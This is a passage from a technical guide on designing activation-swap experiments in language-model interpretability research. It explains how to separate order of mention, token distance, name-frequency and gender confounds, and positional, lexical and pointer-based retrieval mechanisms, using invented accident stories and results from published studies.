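A filler sentence can separate these explanations. In the source with new names, Omar's fire comes first and Vera's flood second. Only this source gets the filler, "It was a cold and very windy day.", which also has nine tokens. The table shows where each kind of pointer would lead in the unchanged base story.

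| Filler in the source | Order of mention | Index from the start | Distance from the question mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Paul | Paul | Paul |
| Before the story | Paul | "Who" | Paul |
| Before the question | Paul | Paul | Nora |
| In both places | Paul | "Who" | Nora |

Filler before the story tests the index, and filler before the question tests the distance. When both fillers are present, only the order pointer leads to "Paul". An answer of "Nora" would be ambiguous, because it is also the answer if the swap has no effect. If the swap copies the agent or the answer word, the answer is "Vera" in every row.

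Nobody seems to have run this test on questions about agents, but several experiments with other templates separate order of mention from token position. Dai and colleagues tested whether the direction that sorts boxes by order of mention actually sorts them by token index. They put phrases of different lengths, such as "I will find out that", before their lists. The value along the direction correlated strongly with order and hardly at all with phrase length, which rules out an index counted from the start of the text. The experiment does little to rule out distance, though, because adding a phrase at the front doesn't change the distances within the list or from the list to the question.

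Their next test held the index fixed and varied the order. They repeated a stock fact, such as "the PC is in Box Z", before some boxes, so that the second distinct box in one text had the same token index as the third in another. The direction still sorted the boxes by order. This interpretation assumes that a repeated fact counts only once, and the test examined only what the vectors contain, not their effect on answers.

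In their strongest test, they inserted a long run of "ah, ah, ..." after the first object and box, then moved the first box's vector one step along the direction. In the original texts, this step made Llama2-7B answer with the second object. If the step encoded a move to the second box's original token position, it would now land on an "ah", and the answer shouldn't change to the second object. The results were similar with and without the interjections, so the step seems to encode a move to the next item.

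RoPE also let Feng and Steinhardt swap the positions of two people's vectors without changing the text. They changed only the index that attention uses for each vector, and this hardly affected the answers. When they moved the two countries past each other in the same way, one token at a time, the probabilities shifted slightly toward whichever country moved to a later position, regardless of which person the question was about.

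They regard this drift as a bias rather than part of how the model matches people with countries. RoPE tends to reduce attention to distant tokens, which would favour later ones. The bias matters when researchers score swaps by changes in probability, because a swap that makes an answer appear closer to the question could raise its probability without changing who did what. One correction subtracts each answer's typical log probability across all the questions. For the flood story, that means also asking who caused the fire. If the swap raises the log probability of "Paul" equally on both questions, the increase isn't evidence about the agent of the flood. The other correction gives all the possible answers the same apparent position.

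Zhou ran the most direct comparison of order and distance, using the same kind of averaged vectors as in his tests of fact order. He calculated the vectors from lists whose facts were all the same length, then added them in new lists of four facts under eight length conditions. Some conditions had one longer fact, one had two longer facts, one had filler after the first and third facts, and one had a filler paragraph before the question.

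He compared order with two versions of distance. Suppose the four facts are normally 40, 30, 20 and 10 tokens before the question.

- **Absolute distance:** A vector for the second fact would mean "30 tokens back". If 20 tokens of filler come before the question, the fourth fact is now 30 tokens back, so the model should answer with the fourth fact.
- **Relative distance:** A vector for moving from the first fact to the third would mean "20 tokens closer". If the 20 tokens of filler come after the first fact instead, that fact is 60 tokens back, and 20 tokens closer is 40. The second fact, at 30, is nearest.

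Zhou counted only cases where order and distance predicted different facts and neither predicted the original answer. The table gives the share of answers that followed order minus the share that followed distance.

| Comparison | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order minus absolute distance | 72.1 points | 58.9 points | 28.4 points |
| Order minus relative distance | 60.7 points | 65.2 points | 17.6 points |

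Order was the better predictor in all three models. Its margins were smaller in Llama, probably because the added vectors seldom worked there at all. Across the eight conditions, they produced the answer predicted by order in 12–28% of cases in Llama, compared with 48–71% in Qwen and 47–55% in Gemma. Vectors that Zhou calculated from lists of mixed lengths led to the same conclusion.

The filler didn't seem to count as a fact either, since it would then have shifted the numbering of the facts after it. The numbering also seems to run from the start of the list. When Zhou cut eight-fact lists short, the direction from the first fact to a later one hardly changed, with a median cosine of 0.99 for facts before the last remaining one. So adding a third accident to the end of the flood story should leave the marks for the first two mostly unchanged.

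### How much filler is safe

Filler separates order from distance only if the model still finds facts the same way when filler is added. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this with Gemma-2-2B on lists of which object is in which box. They wrote 1,000 filler sentences that introduce nothing to keep track of, such as "this is a known fact", and inserted up to 500 tokens of them between neighbouring facts.

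Adding filler changed little at first, even when it made the text ten times as long. With more filler, the model relied less on the word that goes with the answer. It relied slightly more on order of mention, but that signal became less precise, so more answers came from a nearby fact instead of the exact one. At about 10,000 tokens, the order signal had almost vanished for the first half of the list, except for the first fact. A sentence or two of filler in the flood story adds far less text than this. In a story of several thousand words, a failed swap might mean only that the order signal had blurred.

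Order works less well in the middle of a long list, and the number of facts matters more here than the number of tokens, at least at the lengths tested. Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded lists of 3 to 19 facts to the length of a 20-fact list, and the padded lists behaved much like unpadded lists with the same number of facts. Anyone who lengthens a story to test for distance should therefore add filler rather than more accidents.

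### Models that encode position differently

Nearly all this evidence comes from models that use RoPE in every layer. Some newer models alternate between local layers, where a token attends only to nearby tokens, and global layers, where it can attend to the whole text. Some of these models apply RoPE only in the local layers.

Enouen and Galhotra repeated the swaps of Gur-Arieh and colleagues on 22 models, using lists of 20 facts. In both papers, "positional" refers to a fact's place in the list, not its token index. Enouen and Galhotra divided the number of positional answers by the number that came from the other two mechanisms (the word that goes with the answer, and the direct pointer). The ratio was at least 0.59 in all 13 models that apply RoPE uniformly and at most 0.53 in all nine that vary it. It ranged from 1.85 in Qwen2.5-72B to 0.28 in the smallest Gemma-4.

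The gap between the groups is narrow and appears in the average over 29 tasks, but not in every task. The ratio also leaves out answers that fit none of the three explanations, which made up as much as 43% of the total in one model. In Gemma-4-12B, the swap had no effect in 40% of cases, even though it copied four tokens at once.

The models also differ in size and training data, so Enouen and Galhotra then used small models of 665 million parameters that differed only in their attention and position encoding. All were trained on texts of up to 16,000 tokens.

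| Design | Ratio of order to other mechanisms | Accuracy in reading order from the vectors |
|---|---|---|
| RoPE in every layer, all global | 0.30 | 94.8% |
| RoPE in every layer, half local | 0.40 | 91.6% |
| RoPE in local layers only | 0.14 | 82.7% |

Local layers alone didn't reduce the use of order, but removing RoPE from the global layers halved it. The last column comes from a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts each answer's place in the list from its vector. A similar probe for the object that goes with each answer was about 99% accurate in all three designs, so the loss was specific to order. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that the local layers have position information but attend to only 128 tokens, while the global layers attend to the whole list but have no explicit position information for working out the order.

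On this account, order of mention is distinct from token position, but the model needs token position to compute it. A swap that reveals an order pointer in one model may then fail in another because the second model relies more on the words themselves. The number of facts also matters. Gemma-3-4B is one of the models that vary RoPE, and order had a ratio of only 0.48 in its 20-fact lists, yet the same model clearly followed order in Zhou's four-fact lists. For a story with two accidents, an order pointer is therefore still a serious alternative explanation, even in these newer designs.

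## Names: how frequency, gender and spelling can flip an answer

When a swap only damages the right answer and the model defaults to the other name, the result depends partly on the names. Controlling sentence order and token position doesn't prevent this.

### A success with nothing transferred

Before a language model computes probabilities for the next token, it gives every token a score called a logit. The difference between two names' logits is the logarithm of the odds between them. Take a flood story about Paul, a common name, and Silas, a rarer one. Suppose that "Paul" starts with an advantage of 1.5 regardless of what happens in the story, and that the story adds 3 to the name of whoever caused the flood. (These numbers are invented.)

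Now suppose that a swap brings nothing over from the source and merely damages the story's contribution, reducing it from 3 to 1.

| Agent in the base story | Log-odds of "Paul" before | Log-odds of "Paul" after | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silas | 1.5 − 3 = −1.5 | 1.5 − 1 = +0.5 | Changes to "Paul" |
| Paul | 1.5 + 3 = 4.5 | 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 | Stays "Paul" |

Suppose a model always answers "Paul", whatever the story says. If Silas is the agent in every base story and Paul is the agent in every source story, the agent hypothesis predicts "Paul" every time, so swap accuracy is 100%. If the names are reversed in half the pairs, accuracy is 50%. Running each pair in both directions exposes the bias, because the swap always succeeds in one direction and always fails in the other.

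The usual check that the model answers both stories correctly before the swap doesn't help, because the model passes it here. The damage flips the answer whenever the common name's advantage is larger than what remains of the story's contribution (here 1) but smaller than the original contribution (here 3).

Measuring logits instead of answers removes the names' advantage, but it doesn't show that anything was transferred. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) recommends the logit difference between the two answers, scaled so that 0 is the unaltered base run and 1 is the source run. In the example, the two runs have logit differences of −1.5 and 4.5. The swap moves the logit difference by 2 towards the source's answer in both directions, so it scores 0.33 (2 out of 6) both ways. A swap that entirely erased the story's contribution would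 score 0.5, so a score of up to 0.5 could come from damage alone.

An advantage of 1.5 in log-odds means odds of about 4.5 to 1, which isn't extreme. In *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2021) counted how often 3,757 first names appear in an open copy of GPT-2's training text. The median count was 13,593 for names most common among white men and 679 for those most common among Hispanic women, a ratio of 20, or about 3 in log-odds. The gap is probably smaller in a story that mentions both names, because mentioning a name makes the model far more likely to predict it.

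Two papers also give some reason to expect a damaged answer to drift towards the more common name. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found units in the last layer that raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. In Pythia 410M, a small open model, the output was closer to plain word frequencies when the model was less certain. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) attributes a similar tendency to a fixed term that the model adds near its output. Removing that term made rare words more likely, though less so in larger models.

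Both results concern words in general. Nobody seems to have measured how the frequency of a name affects a swap, so the size of the problem in real story experiments is unknown.

### Frequency, token count and gender go together

Researchers can't easily vary a name's frequency alone. Wolfe and Caliskan found that common names were much more likely to be a single token, with rank correlations of 0.63 to 0.84 across four models. BERT's tokenizer kept 61.9% of white men's names whole, but only 8.1% of Black women's. So using only one-token names keeps stories aligned, but also selects for common names and, in most of these models, for men's names.

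Rare names may also respond differently to the swap itself. Wolfe and Caliskan put every name into the same 1,000 sentences and compared its vectors from one sentence to the next. The rarer the name, the more alike its vectors were, with correlations between −0.52 and −0.76. The vector at a rare name therefore seems to contain less about the surrounding text, and copying it might transfer less about the story even if the model processes both names in the same way. (They also reported that rare names change more between layers, but Wolfe (2022), in *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41*, withdrew that result after finding a bug.)

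In *Nichelle and Nancy*, An and Rudinger (2023) tried to separate these traits using multiple-choice questions about social situations, where changing a person's name shouldn't change the answer. For each of 686 names, they recorded which words in the wrong options tended to mislead a BERT model when that name was in the story. They then tested whether this profile could predict the name's group. If the model treated the groups alike, the predictions would be right about half the time.

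The guesses were almost always right, even when the groups differed in only one of gender, race or token count. Exceptions included one-token names of Asian men and Asian women, which were indistinguishable. The effects were weaker in RoBERTa and GPT-2. Further training on questions with a balanced mixture of names did little to remove the differences, so they probably come from the original training text.

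These models are old and small, and the evidence from newer ones is less direct. *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (2025) reports that several models were best at finding answers in a passage when the answer was a name or other term that occurred roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times in training text, and worse when it was rarer or more common. The most common names are therefore not necessarily the safest, and some, such as Mark and Grace, are also ordinary words.

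Some names are associated with a famous person. Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord found in *You are grounded!* that models' continuations of "Donald is a" differed substantially from those for other names, because of the association with Trump.

### When "which person" means "which gender"

Gender can also mislead when the swap does transfer something, because it may transfer only the agent's gender. In the original flood pair, Nora is a woman and Paul is a man. If the copied vector held only "a man caused the flood", the model could still give the expected answer, "Paul", because he is the only man in the base story.

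Gender can also look like an order pointer. In the renamed source, Omar lit the stove and Vera opened the valve. A site that held only the gender of the flood's agent would leave the answer as "Nora". If Omar and Vera changed places, the same site would produce "Paul", as would a pointer to the second fact. If each story has two women or two men, gender can't distinguish the two agents.

Zhou encountered this confound when he reversed the order of two facts. He found one direction that flipped with the facts and a second that stayed the same, so the second seemed to mark which person the question named.

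But in all eight sets of names that he used to calculate these directions, the first person was a woman. The second direction separated 64 new pairs by whether a woman or a man came first. This showed up because some of the new pairs put a man first. New names alone wouldn't have revealed it, since a direction for gender also works on the names of new women and men.

Names can also become tied to roles during training. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small models on sequences with the pattern ABA or ABB. In some training sets, certain tokens appeared only as A and others only as B. Li and Webb then swapped the average activity for the two roles at one token and counted how often the model switched to the other pattern's answer. It switched 98% of the time when any token could fill either role, and almost never when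 every token had a fixed role, even though accuracy on ordinary test sequences was near its ceiling in both cases.

Name confounds matter most to anyone who trains a model on their own stories before running swaps. If Nora always causes floods in the training stories, the model can learn to link her name with floods without representing her as the agent.

### Separating a name from its place

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) made the best-known attempt to separate a name signal from a position signal in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how GPT-2 small, an early 12-layer model, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right word is "Mary", the name that appears only once.

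They found four attention heads that collect information at the second "John" and make later heads attend less to the first one. The four heads could use a name signal (avoid "John") or a position signal (avoid the place where the repeated name first appeared). In an ordinary sentence, both signals lead to "Mary".

To separate them, Wang and colleagues copied the output of these heads from altered sentences:

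- **Unrelated names in the same places:** The position signal stays the same, and the name signal becomes irrelevant.
- **"When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to":** The name signal stays the same, but the position signal reverses.
- **"When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to":** Both signals reverse.

Combining these changes gives six cases. The table shows the average logit of the correct name minus that of the repeated name, so a negative number means the model gave the wrong name a higher logit on average.

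| Name signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing the name signal alone halved the difference, but the right name still came out ahead. Reversing the position signal alone was enough to put the wrong name ahead. The six results fit a simple sum quite well:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

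Each signal counts as +1 when original and −1 when reversed, and an unrelated name counts as 0. The average error was 7% of the unaltered difference. Position had more than twice the weight of the name. A researcher who tested only the sentence that reverses both position and name would have seen the largest effect in the table and could have attributed all of it to the name.

Wang and colleagues then looked at the earlier heads that feed these four. Copying the earlier heads' output from sentences with altered positions had at least 88% of the effect of changing the four heads directly, compared with less than 8% when the sentences had a different repeated name in the same place. At that stage, the model seems to use almost only position.

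The middle row of the table is a useful addition to the flood design because an unrelated name removes the name signal without contradicting it. The researcher can then tell a site that has lost information from one that has received the wrong information. The replacement should be another ordinary name. Zhang and Nanda compared this method with adding random noise to the repeated name in the same task and found that the two methods picked out different heads. With noise, one head that normally helps appeared to do harm, probably because the noise produced inputs unlike those the model normally receives.

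Wang and colleagues drew names at random from a list of 100 single-token names. This stops differences in name frequency from favouring one side on average, but it doesn't show how much such a difference affects any single pair.

### Choosing the names

These rules deal with most of the problems above.

1. **Check the tokens in a sentence.** Names should have the same number of tokens in every model under study. "Nancy" is one token in BERT but can be two in GPT-2, as An and Rudinger point out. The team behind *MIB* checked each of its 166 names after the words "I am". The context matters because many tokenizers treat a name after a space differently from the same name at the very start of a text, which is where "Nora" stands in the flood story.
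2. **Remove names with other meanings.** This covers ordinary words and names that strongly suggest one famous person.
3. **Measure each name's advantage** in a neutral story, as described below.
4. **Match the names within each story.** The two people should have the same gender and a similar advantage. Use some stories with two women and others with two men, so that the result doesn't depend on one group.
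5. **Require different first tokens, and score the whole name.** If two names begin with the same token, the first token of the answer can't distinguish them. Whole answers also reveal mixtures. In one late-layer swap, Zhou's Gemma model answered "baked apple crumble", which joined the first word of the source's dish to the base's dish.
6. **Rotate the names.** Every name should appear in every role and every place equally often. Zhou did this with both people and foods in his four-fact lists.
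7. **Hold some names out.** Names that helped to choose a layer or calculate a direction shouldn't appear in the final test. *MIB* divides its names, objects and places into four groups with no overlap.

One-token names are not hard to find. Dai and colleagues had a pool of 523, and 224 one-token objects. Testing on held-out names guards against results that depend on particular names, but not against a trait that all the names share, as Zhou's gender direction shows. Rules 4 and 6 address such shared traits.

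For the third rule, a neutral story mentions both people without indicating who was responsible: "Paul and Silas were in the house when the cellar flooded. Who caused the flood?" The researcher records the logit of "Paul" minus that of "Silas", then repeats this with Silas named first. If the difference is 1.9 with Paul first and 1.1 with Silas first, the average, 1.5, is the advantage of the name "Paul" over "Silas". Half the gap, 0.4, is the advantage of coming first.

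A model may well answer a neutral question with "nobody" or "it is unclear", and the logits of the two names are then a poor guide to its behaviour in a real story. The experimental stories provide a check. In the first example, the log-odds of "Paul" were 4.5 when he caused the flood and −1.5 when Silas did. Their average is again 1.5, and the story's contribution is half the difference between them, or 3. This assumes that the story contributes equally to both names, which may not be true for very rare names.

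Matching reduces the risk but can't remove it. If a swap erases everything the story contributed, even an advantage of 0.1 decides the answer. Reporting swap accuracy separately for pairs where the predicted name has the higher advantage and pairs where it has the lower one can help detect this. A large gap between the two accuracies suggests damage, whereas a site that transfers the agent should have high accuracy on both sets.

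### Outcome words

Some questions ask for the outcome instead of the agent, such as "What happened after Nora opened the valve?" The same rules apply to these answers, because models also rely on the frequency of ordinary words. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) tested whether models could tell that one statement follows from another. The models made more mistakes when word frequency favored the wrong answer, especially after further training on this kind of task.

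Some outcomes also fit an action better than others. Opening a valve can plausibly cause a flood, and lighting a stove can plausibly cause a fire, so a model could answer questions about either without using the stated outcome. Suppose the base story is "Nora opened the valve and the kitchen burned", and in the source story her valve floods the cellar. A swap that damages the stated outcome could move the answer from the fire to the flood simply because floods are associated with valves.

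Matching "flood" and "fire" for frequency doesn't solve this. The researcher has to measure the log-odds of the two outcomes after each action, in a version of the story that leaves the outcome out. Here is an invented example:

| Action | Log-odds of flood over fire |
|---|---|
| Opened the valve | +4 |
| Lit the stove | −3 |

The average, 0.5, is a general advantage for "flood", and matching for frequency could correct only this part. Half the gap between the rows, 3.5, is the effect of how well each outcome fits its action. Both numbers should be close to zero.

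Arbitrary pairings of actions and outcomes come closest to making each outcome equally plausible for either action. If Nora presses the left switch and Paul the right one, a lamp lighting or a fan starting is no more plausible for one switch than for the other. However, the story then no longer tests whether the model uses its knowledge of causes, which may be what a researcher wants to study.

When an imbalance is unavoidable, it is safer for the predicted answer to be the less plausible one. In the drinks experiment by Prakash and colleagues, the swap changed the model's answer about the contents of Carla's cup from coffee to beer. Coffee is more likely to be in a cup, so if the swap had only damaged the model's processing and caused it to give the more plausible answer, that answer would still have been coffee.

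## Building pairs on which the explanations disagree

Reordering sentences, adding filler and matching names each deal with one rival explanation. A pair can pass all of those checks and still leave two other explanations predicting the same word. To catch this, a researcher can work out every explanation's prediction for every pair before running the model:

1. List everything the site might hold, including nothing relevant.
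2. Turn each item into a rule that takes a base and a source story and returns the answer expected after the swap.
3. Apply every rule to every pair, and count how often any two rules return the same answer.
4. Change the stories and count again, until no two rules that matter ever agree.

Each rule takes a few lines of code, because the script that writes the stories already has the order, the agents and the events. The counting doesn't require a language model.

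### Four accidents, four answers

A story about two people has only two names to offer, so four explanations can't all predict different ones. With four people they can.

| Order of mention | Base story | Source story |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nora, flood | Paul, flood |
| 2 | Paul, fire | Ines, crash |
| 3 | Ines, crash | Nora, fire |
| 4 | Omar, outage | Omar, outage |
| Question | Who caused the outage? | Who caused the fire? |
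| Answer | Omar | Nora |

Each entry stands for a full sentence, like those in the earlier stories. These are the predictions for a swap at the last token:

| What the site might hold | Its value in the source run | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which fact to read, by order of mention | The third | Ines |
| The event in the question | The fire | Paul |
| A pointer to the name that answers the question | Nora | Nora |
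| The agent of the event in the question | Nora | Nora |
| The answer word | "Nora" | Nora |
| Nothing relevant | – | Omar |

An answer of "Ines" now points to order of mention, "Paul" to the event, and "Omar" to a swap with no effect. Three explanations still predict "Nora", and rearranging the facts won't distinguish them because all three start from the source's answer.

The next table gives the share of pairs on which two explanations predict the same answer. The label "Source's answer" covers all three explanations that predict "Nora". In the random design, a script randomly chooses the order, the agents and both questions.

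| Explanations compared | Original two-fact pair | Random four-fact pairs | Four-fact pair above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order and event | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Order and source's answer | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| Event and source's answer | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Order and no effect | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Event and no effect | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| Source's answer and no effect | 0% | 25% | 0% |

In the random design, each of the four predictions is equally likely to be any of the four base names, independently of the others. Any given two predictions coincide in 25% of story pairs, and there are six ways to choose the two, so all four predictions differ in only 4! ÷ 4⁴ = 24/256 of story pairs, or about 9%. With 20 facts, the share is (20 × 19 × 18 × 17) ÷ 20⁴, or about 73%. Random sampling therefore works reasonably well for long lists, but short stories need deliberate construction.

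It is easy to miss pairs on which an explanation predicts the same answer as a swap with no effect, because that answer is never surprising. In the addition task from *MIB*, swapping in the carry from a random sum should leave the answer unchanged half the time, so the benchmark adds pairs on which the answer has to change. The position hypothesis also predicts no change on one of the three kinds of pair in the multiple-choice task, those that change only the option letters. When *Programmable Semantic Interventions* swapped a random part of the vector in this task, the position hypothesis scored 33% in all three models, about the same as if the swap had done nothing.

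The four-fact pair has a hidden overlap of this kind. Suppose the swap brought over the source's facts and the model used them to answer the base's question. Omar causes the outage in both stories, so the model would answer "Omar", just as it would without the swap. A single vector at the last token seems unlikely to bring over the facts, and Gandikota and colleagues found little sign of this in their picture experiment. It is more plausible when a researcher copies vectors at many of the story's tokens.

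Adding a fifth person removes the overlap. The base story now ends with Vera causing a leak. In the source story, Paul causes the flood, Vera the outage, Nora the fire, Omar the crash, and Ines the leak. The existing predictions stay the same, and answering the base story's question from the source story's facts now gives "Vera".

Requiring disagreement excludes some pairs. If the order pointer and "no effect" must predict different names, the source and base questions can't be about facts in the same position. The base question above is about the fourth fact, so an order pointer copied into the base story can never lead to that fact. Gur-Arieh and colleagues noticed that this slightly lowered the order pointer's average when the base question was about the first or last fact, because the pointer works best in those positions. It therefore helps to report results by the position the pointer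 leads to, as well as by the position the base question is about.

### Position, wording and direct pointers

The four-accident pair follows the pattern that Gur-Arieh and colleagues used for their lists of up to 20 facts. They tested three mechanisms by which a model might find its answer:

- **Positional:** the last token specifies the fact's place in the list. This is the order pointer.
- **Lexical:** the last token specifies the word that the question mentions, and the model reads the answer from the fact containing that word.
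- **Reflexive:** the last token carries a direct pointer to the answer word, which the model has already identified but not yet read.

Attention runs only backwards, so in "Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?", the vector at "Ann" has nothing that a search for "pie" could match. Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose a reflexive mechanism, in which the vector at the story's "pie" stores a pointer back to "Ann". The word "pie" in the question picks up this pointer and passes it to the last token, which uses it to read the name.

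They studied nine models from the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They tested all nine on two tasks, and two of the smaller ones on all ten. In each model, they swapped the last token's whole vector at the last layer before the model retrieves its answer.

When the positional mechanism pointed to the first or last of 20 facts, the model nearly always gave the answer that mechanism predicted. For facts in the middle, it did so only about 20% of the time. Many of the other answers came from facts close to the predicted one, as if the pointer were imprecise. Much of the rest came from the lexical mechanism, which uses the question's word, and the reflexive mechanism, which uses a direct pointer to the answer. Models relied mainly on the reflexive mechanism when the answer came first in its fact, mainly on the lexical mechanism when it came last, and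 on both when it was in between. This pattern was the same across 12 phrasings of the facts for each of two tasks.

Stories with two or three agents could not have shown this. A list of two facts has no middle, and a list of three has only one middle fact and too few names for four explanations to each predict a different answer. The weakness in the middle also increased as the lists grew from 3 facts to 20. A four-accident story can distinguish the mechanisms, but it is probably too short to show how weak the positional mechanism can become.

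The results complicate questions such as "Who caused the fire?", where the answer comes first in its fact. For the middle facts, we would therefore expect a mix of "Ines" and "Nora", with few answers of "Paul". But the agent hypothesis also predicts "Nora", so a direct pointer could be mistaken for an agent variable even in a pair that rules out order as the explanation.

Confounded pairs can also score higher than clean ones. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues arranged for the positional and reflexive mechanisms to lead to the same word, Gemma-2-2B consistently gave that word, including for facts in the middle. A researcher who separated the two mechanisms would see swap accuracy fall, but the result would be more informative.

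### One edit, two questions

Pairs on which all the explanations disagree show which mechanism prevails at the last token. To find where each signal comes from, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used simpler pairs that each test one signal. The base story is always "The pen is in box A and the ball is in box Q." They copied the vectors at "A" and "Q" in the source story onto the same letters in the base story.

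| Name of the pair | Facts in the source, in order | Question | Base answer | Answer if the letters carry the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PosSwap | Ball in Q, pen in A | Which box is the ball in? | Q | A |
| LexSwap | Ball in A, pen in Q | Which box is the ball in? | Q | A |
| RefSwap | Ball in A, pen in Q | What is in box Q? | Ball | Pen |

PosSwap, the earlier example of matching by word, changes only the order of the facts. LexSwap keeps the letters in order and changes the object paired with each. RefSwap makes the same edit as LexSwap. The question comes after the story, so it can't affect the vectors at the letters, and LexSwap and RefSwap differ only in what they test about those vectors.

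Changing only the question changed which layers seemed useful. In Gemma-2-2B, the letters carried the lexical signal in layers 12 to 19 and the reflexive signal in layers 6 to 12. This is probably because a direct pointer needs an extra step, from the story to the question's own word, before it can reach the last token.

Results from blocking attention support this. For questions that ask what is in a box, accuracy fell to 6% when the box's letter in the question could not attend, in layers 8 to 12, to the same letter in the story or to the token after it. For questions that ask which box an object is in, accuracy was still 90% when the object's name could not attend to any of the objects or boxes in the list at any layer.

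### Editing order and wording separately

Swapping the whole vector moves the order of the fact, the question's word and any direct pointer together. Other experiments from 2026 look for the part of the vector that carries each one and edit only that part.

In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) did this inside attention heads, where the match between a query and a key determines how much one token draws on another. They used lists of nine objects in nine boxes and studied nine heads of Llama-3.1-8B that often attend to the right box. For each signal, they compared keys that matched the query with keys that didn't, and took the directions that accounted for the difference.

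To find the part for order, they shuffled the same nine objects, always asked about the same one, and contrasted the box in the matching place with the other boxes. The matching box also held that object, so the object's name might have contributed to the contrast. To guard against this, they tested the result on objects they hadn't asked about before.

To find the part for wording, they replaced the object in both the list and the question, for example "jam" with "pen", and kept its place the same. They then contrasted the keys of the two boxes that held "jam" and "pen" in that place. The part for order usually had two or three dimensions, and the part for wording nine or ten.

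They then exchanged one part at a time between the keys of the right box and another box. Exchanging either part moved some of the head's attention to the other box, and exchanging both moved most of it. Random parts of the same size had almost no effect. Order and wording therefore each contribute to where these heads attend, which a whole-vector swap couldn't have shown. But Lee and colleagues measured attention rather than the model's answers, which might not change if other heads compensate.

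Dai and colleagues made similar edits in their study of people with several attributes and measured the effect on the predicted attribute. They placed the vector at 10,000 points on a plane defined by the person's index and the relation's index. The predictions formed a grid, with one cell for each combination of person and relation. If the same holds for accidents, a researcher could change the person index from Nora's to Paul's while keeping the kind of fact fixed.

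A contrast used to find a part of the model also picks up anything else that differs consistently between the two sets of stories. If every fire in the stories comes third, a contrast between fires and floods will include the event's position, and editing the part found this way will change both the type of event and its position.

Careful pairing may matter less for finding a part of the vector than for testing it. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* trained a part of the vector to hold the position of the correct option in multiple-choice questions, then repeated the training with the same prompts but shuffled which source went with which base. Swap accuracy fell by 0.07 to 1.34 percentage points, depending on the training target. Limiting the variety of sources lowered it by 5.63 points. The options have arbitrary letters, so random pairs probably separate position from letter often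 enough in this task. In two-person stories, the same explanations can agree on every pair, so shuffling wouldn't help.

### When the source's answer is missing from the base story

A direct pointer to "Nora" and a stored copy of the word "Nora" produce the same answer whenever Nora appears in the base story. Gur-Arieh and colleagues distinguished them by using an answer that is absent from the base. In their example base story, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea. In the source, Ann loves cod, which doesn't appear in the base. If the copied vector holds the word "cod", the model should output "cod". If it holds a pointer to "cod", the pointer has no target in the base.

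At the last layer before retrieval, Gemma-2-2B used order of mention instead of answering with the missing word, and often gave the answer from a neighbouring fact. The same happened when the question in the source was about someone who isn't in the base, which removed the word that the lexical mechanism depends on.

A model might avoid answers that don't appear in the text, in which case it wouldn't give a missing word even if that word were stored. When the swap was repeated one layer later to check for this, the model did answer with the missing word, so it wasn't avoiding such answers, and the pointer had become a value within one layer.

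In another check, they left the answer word in the base story but stopped the last token from attending to it. With the swap at the earlier layer, the model could no longer give the source's answer. One layer later, the block made no difference, because the swap had already carried over the word itself.

Zhou tested for a similar change by repeating his swaps at every layer. His source and base lists had different names and foods, so the source's answer never appeared in the base list. In Gemma, swaps after layer 22 mostly made the model answer with the base's own fact and rarely produced the source's complete answer. Swaps after layer 23 produced the first token of the source's answer in 67.0% of cases. The drinks experiment by Prakash and colleagues also used a source answer, "tea", that did not appear in the base story.

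For the accident stories, the change is to rename Nora in the source only. If Vera causes the fire there and the base has no Vera, the predictions become:

| What the site holds | Answer when the source's agent is Vera |
|---|---|
| A pointer to the name that answers the question | No definite prediction, probably "Ines" or a neighbour |
| The agent of the event in the question | Vera |
| The answer word | Vera |

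Repeating the swap at the next layer is essential. Otherwise, a failure to produce "Vera" could mean that the site holds a pointer, that the model tends not to name people who aren't in the story, or that the site holds nothing useful.

The absent-answer test can distinguish a pointer from a stored value, but it can't distinguish an agent variable from a stored answer, because both are stored values. The model outputs "Vera" whether the site holds "the person who caused the fire is Vera" or just "say Vera". Rearranging the names can't change that as long as the question asks for the agent's name.

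### Asking where the agent lives

Asking for a fact that depends on the agent, such as their home town, instead of the agent's name avoids this problem. For example, the base story could open with "Nora lives in Leeds, Paul in Cork, Ines in Bath, Omar in York and Vera in Derry", followed by the original four accidents and the question "Where does the person who caused the outage live?" The source story also keeps its original four accidents, but its question is where the person who caused the fire lives. Its opening sentence lists Nora fifth, with Hull as her home town.

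| What the site might hold | Its value in the source run | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| The agent of the accident in the question | Nora | Leeds |
| The answer word | "Hull" | Hull |
| The accident's place in the order | The third | Bath |
| The accident in the question | The fire | Cork |
| The home town's place in the order | The fifth | Derry |
| Nothing relevant | – | York |

If the site holds the agent, the model has to look up Nora's town in the base story, which gives "Leeds". If the site holds a copied answer, the model gives "Hull", her town in the other story. These answers differ only because Nora lives in a different town in each story. If she lived in Leeds in both, both explanations would predict "Leeds", and the new question would be no better than the old one at telling them apart.

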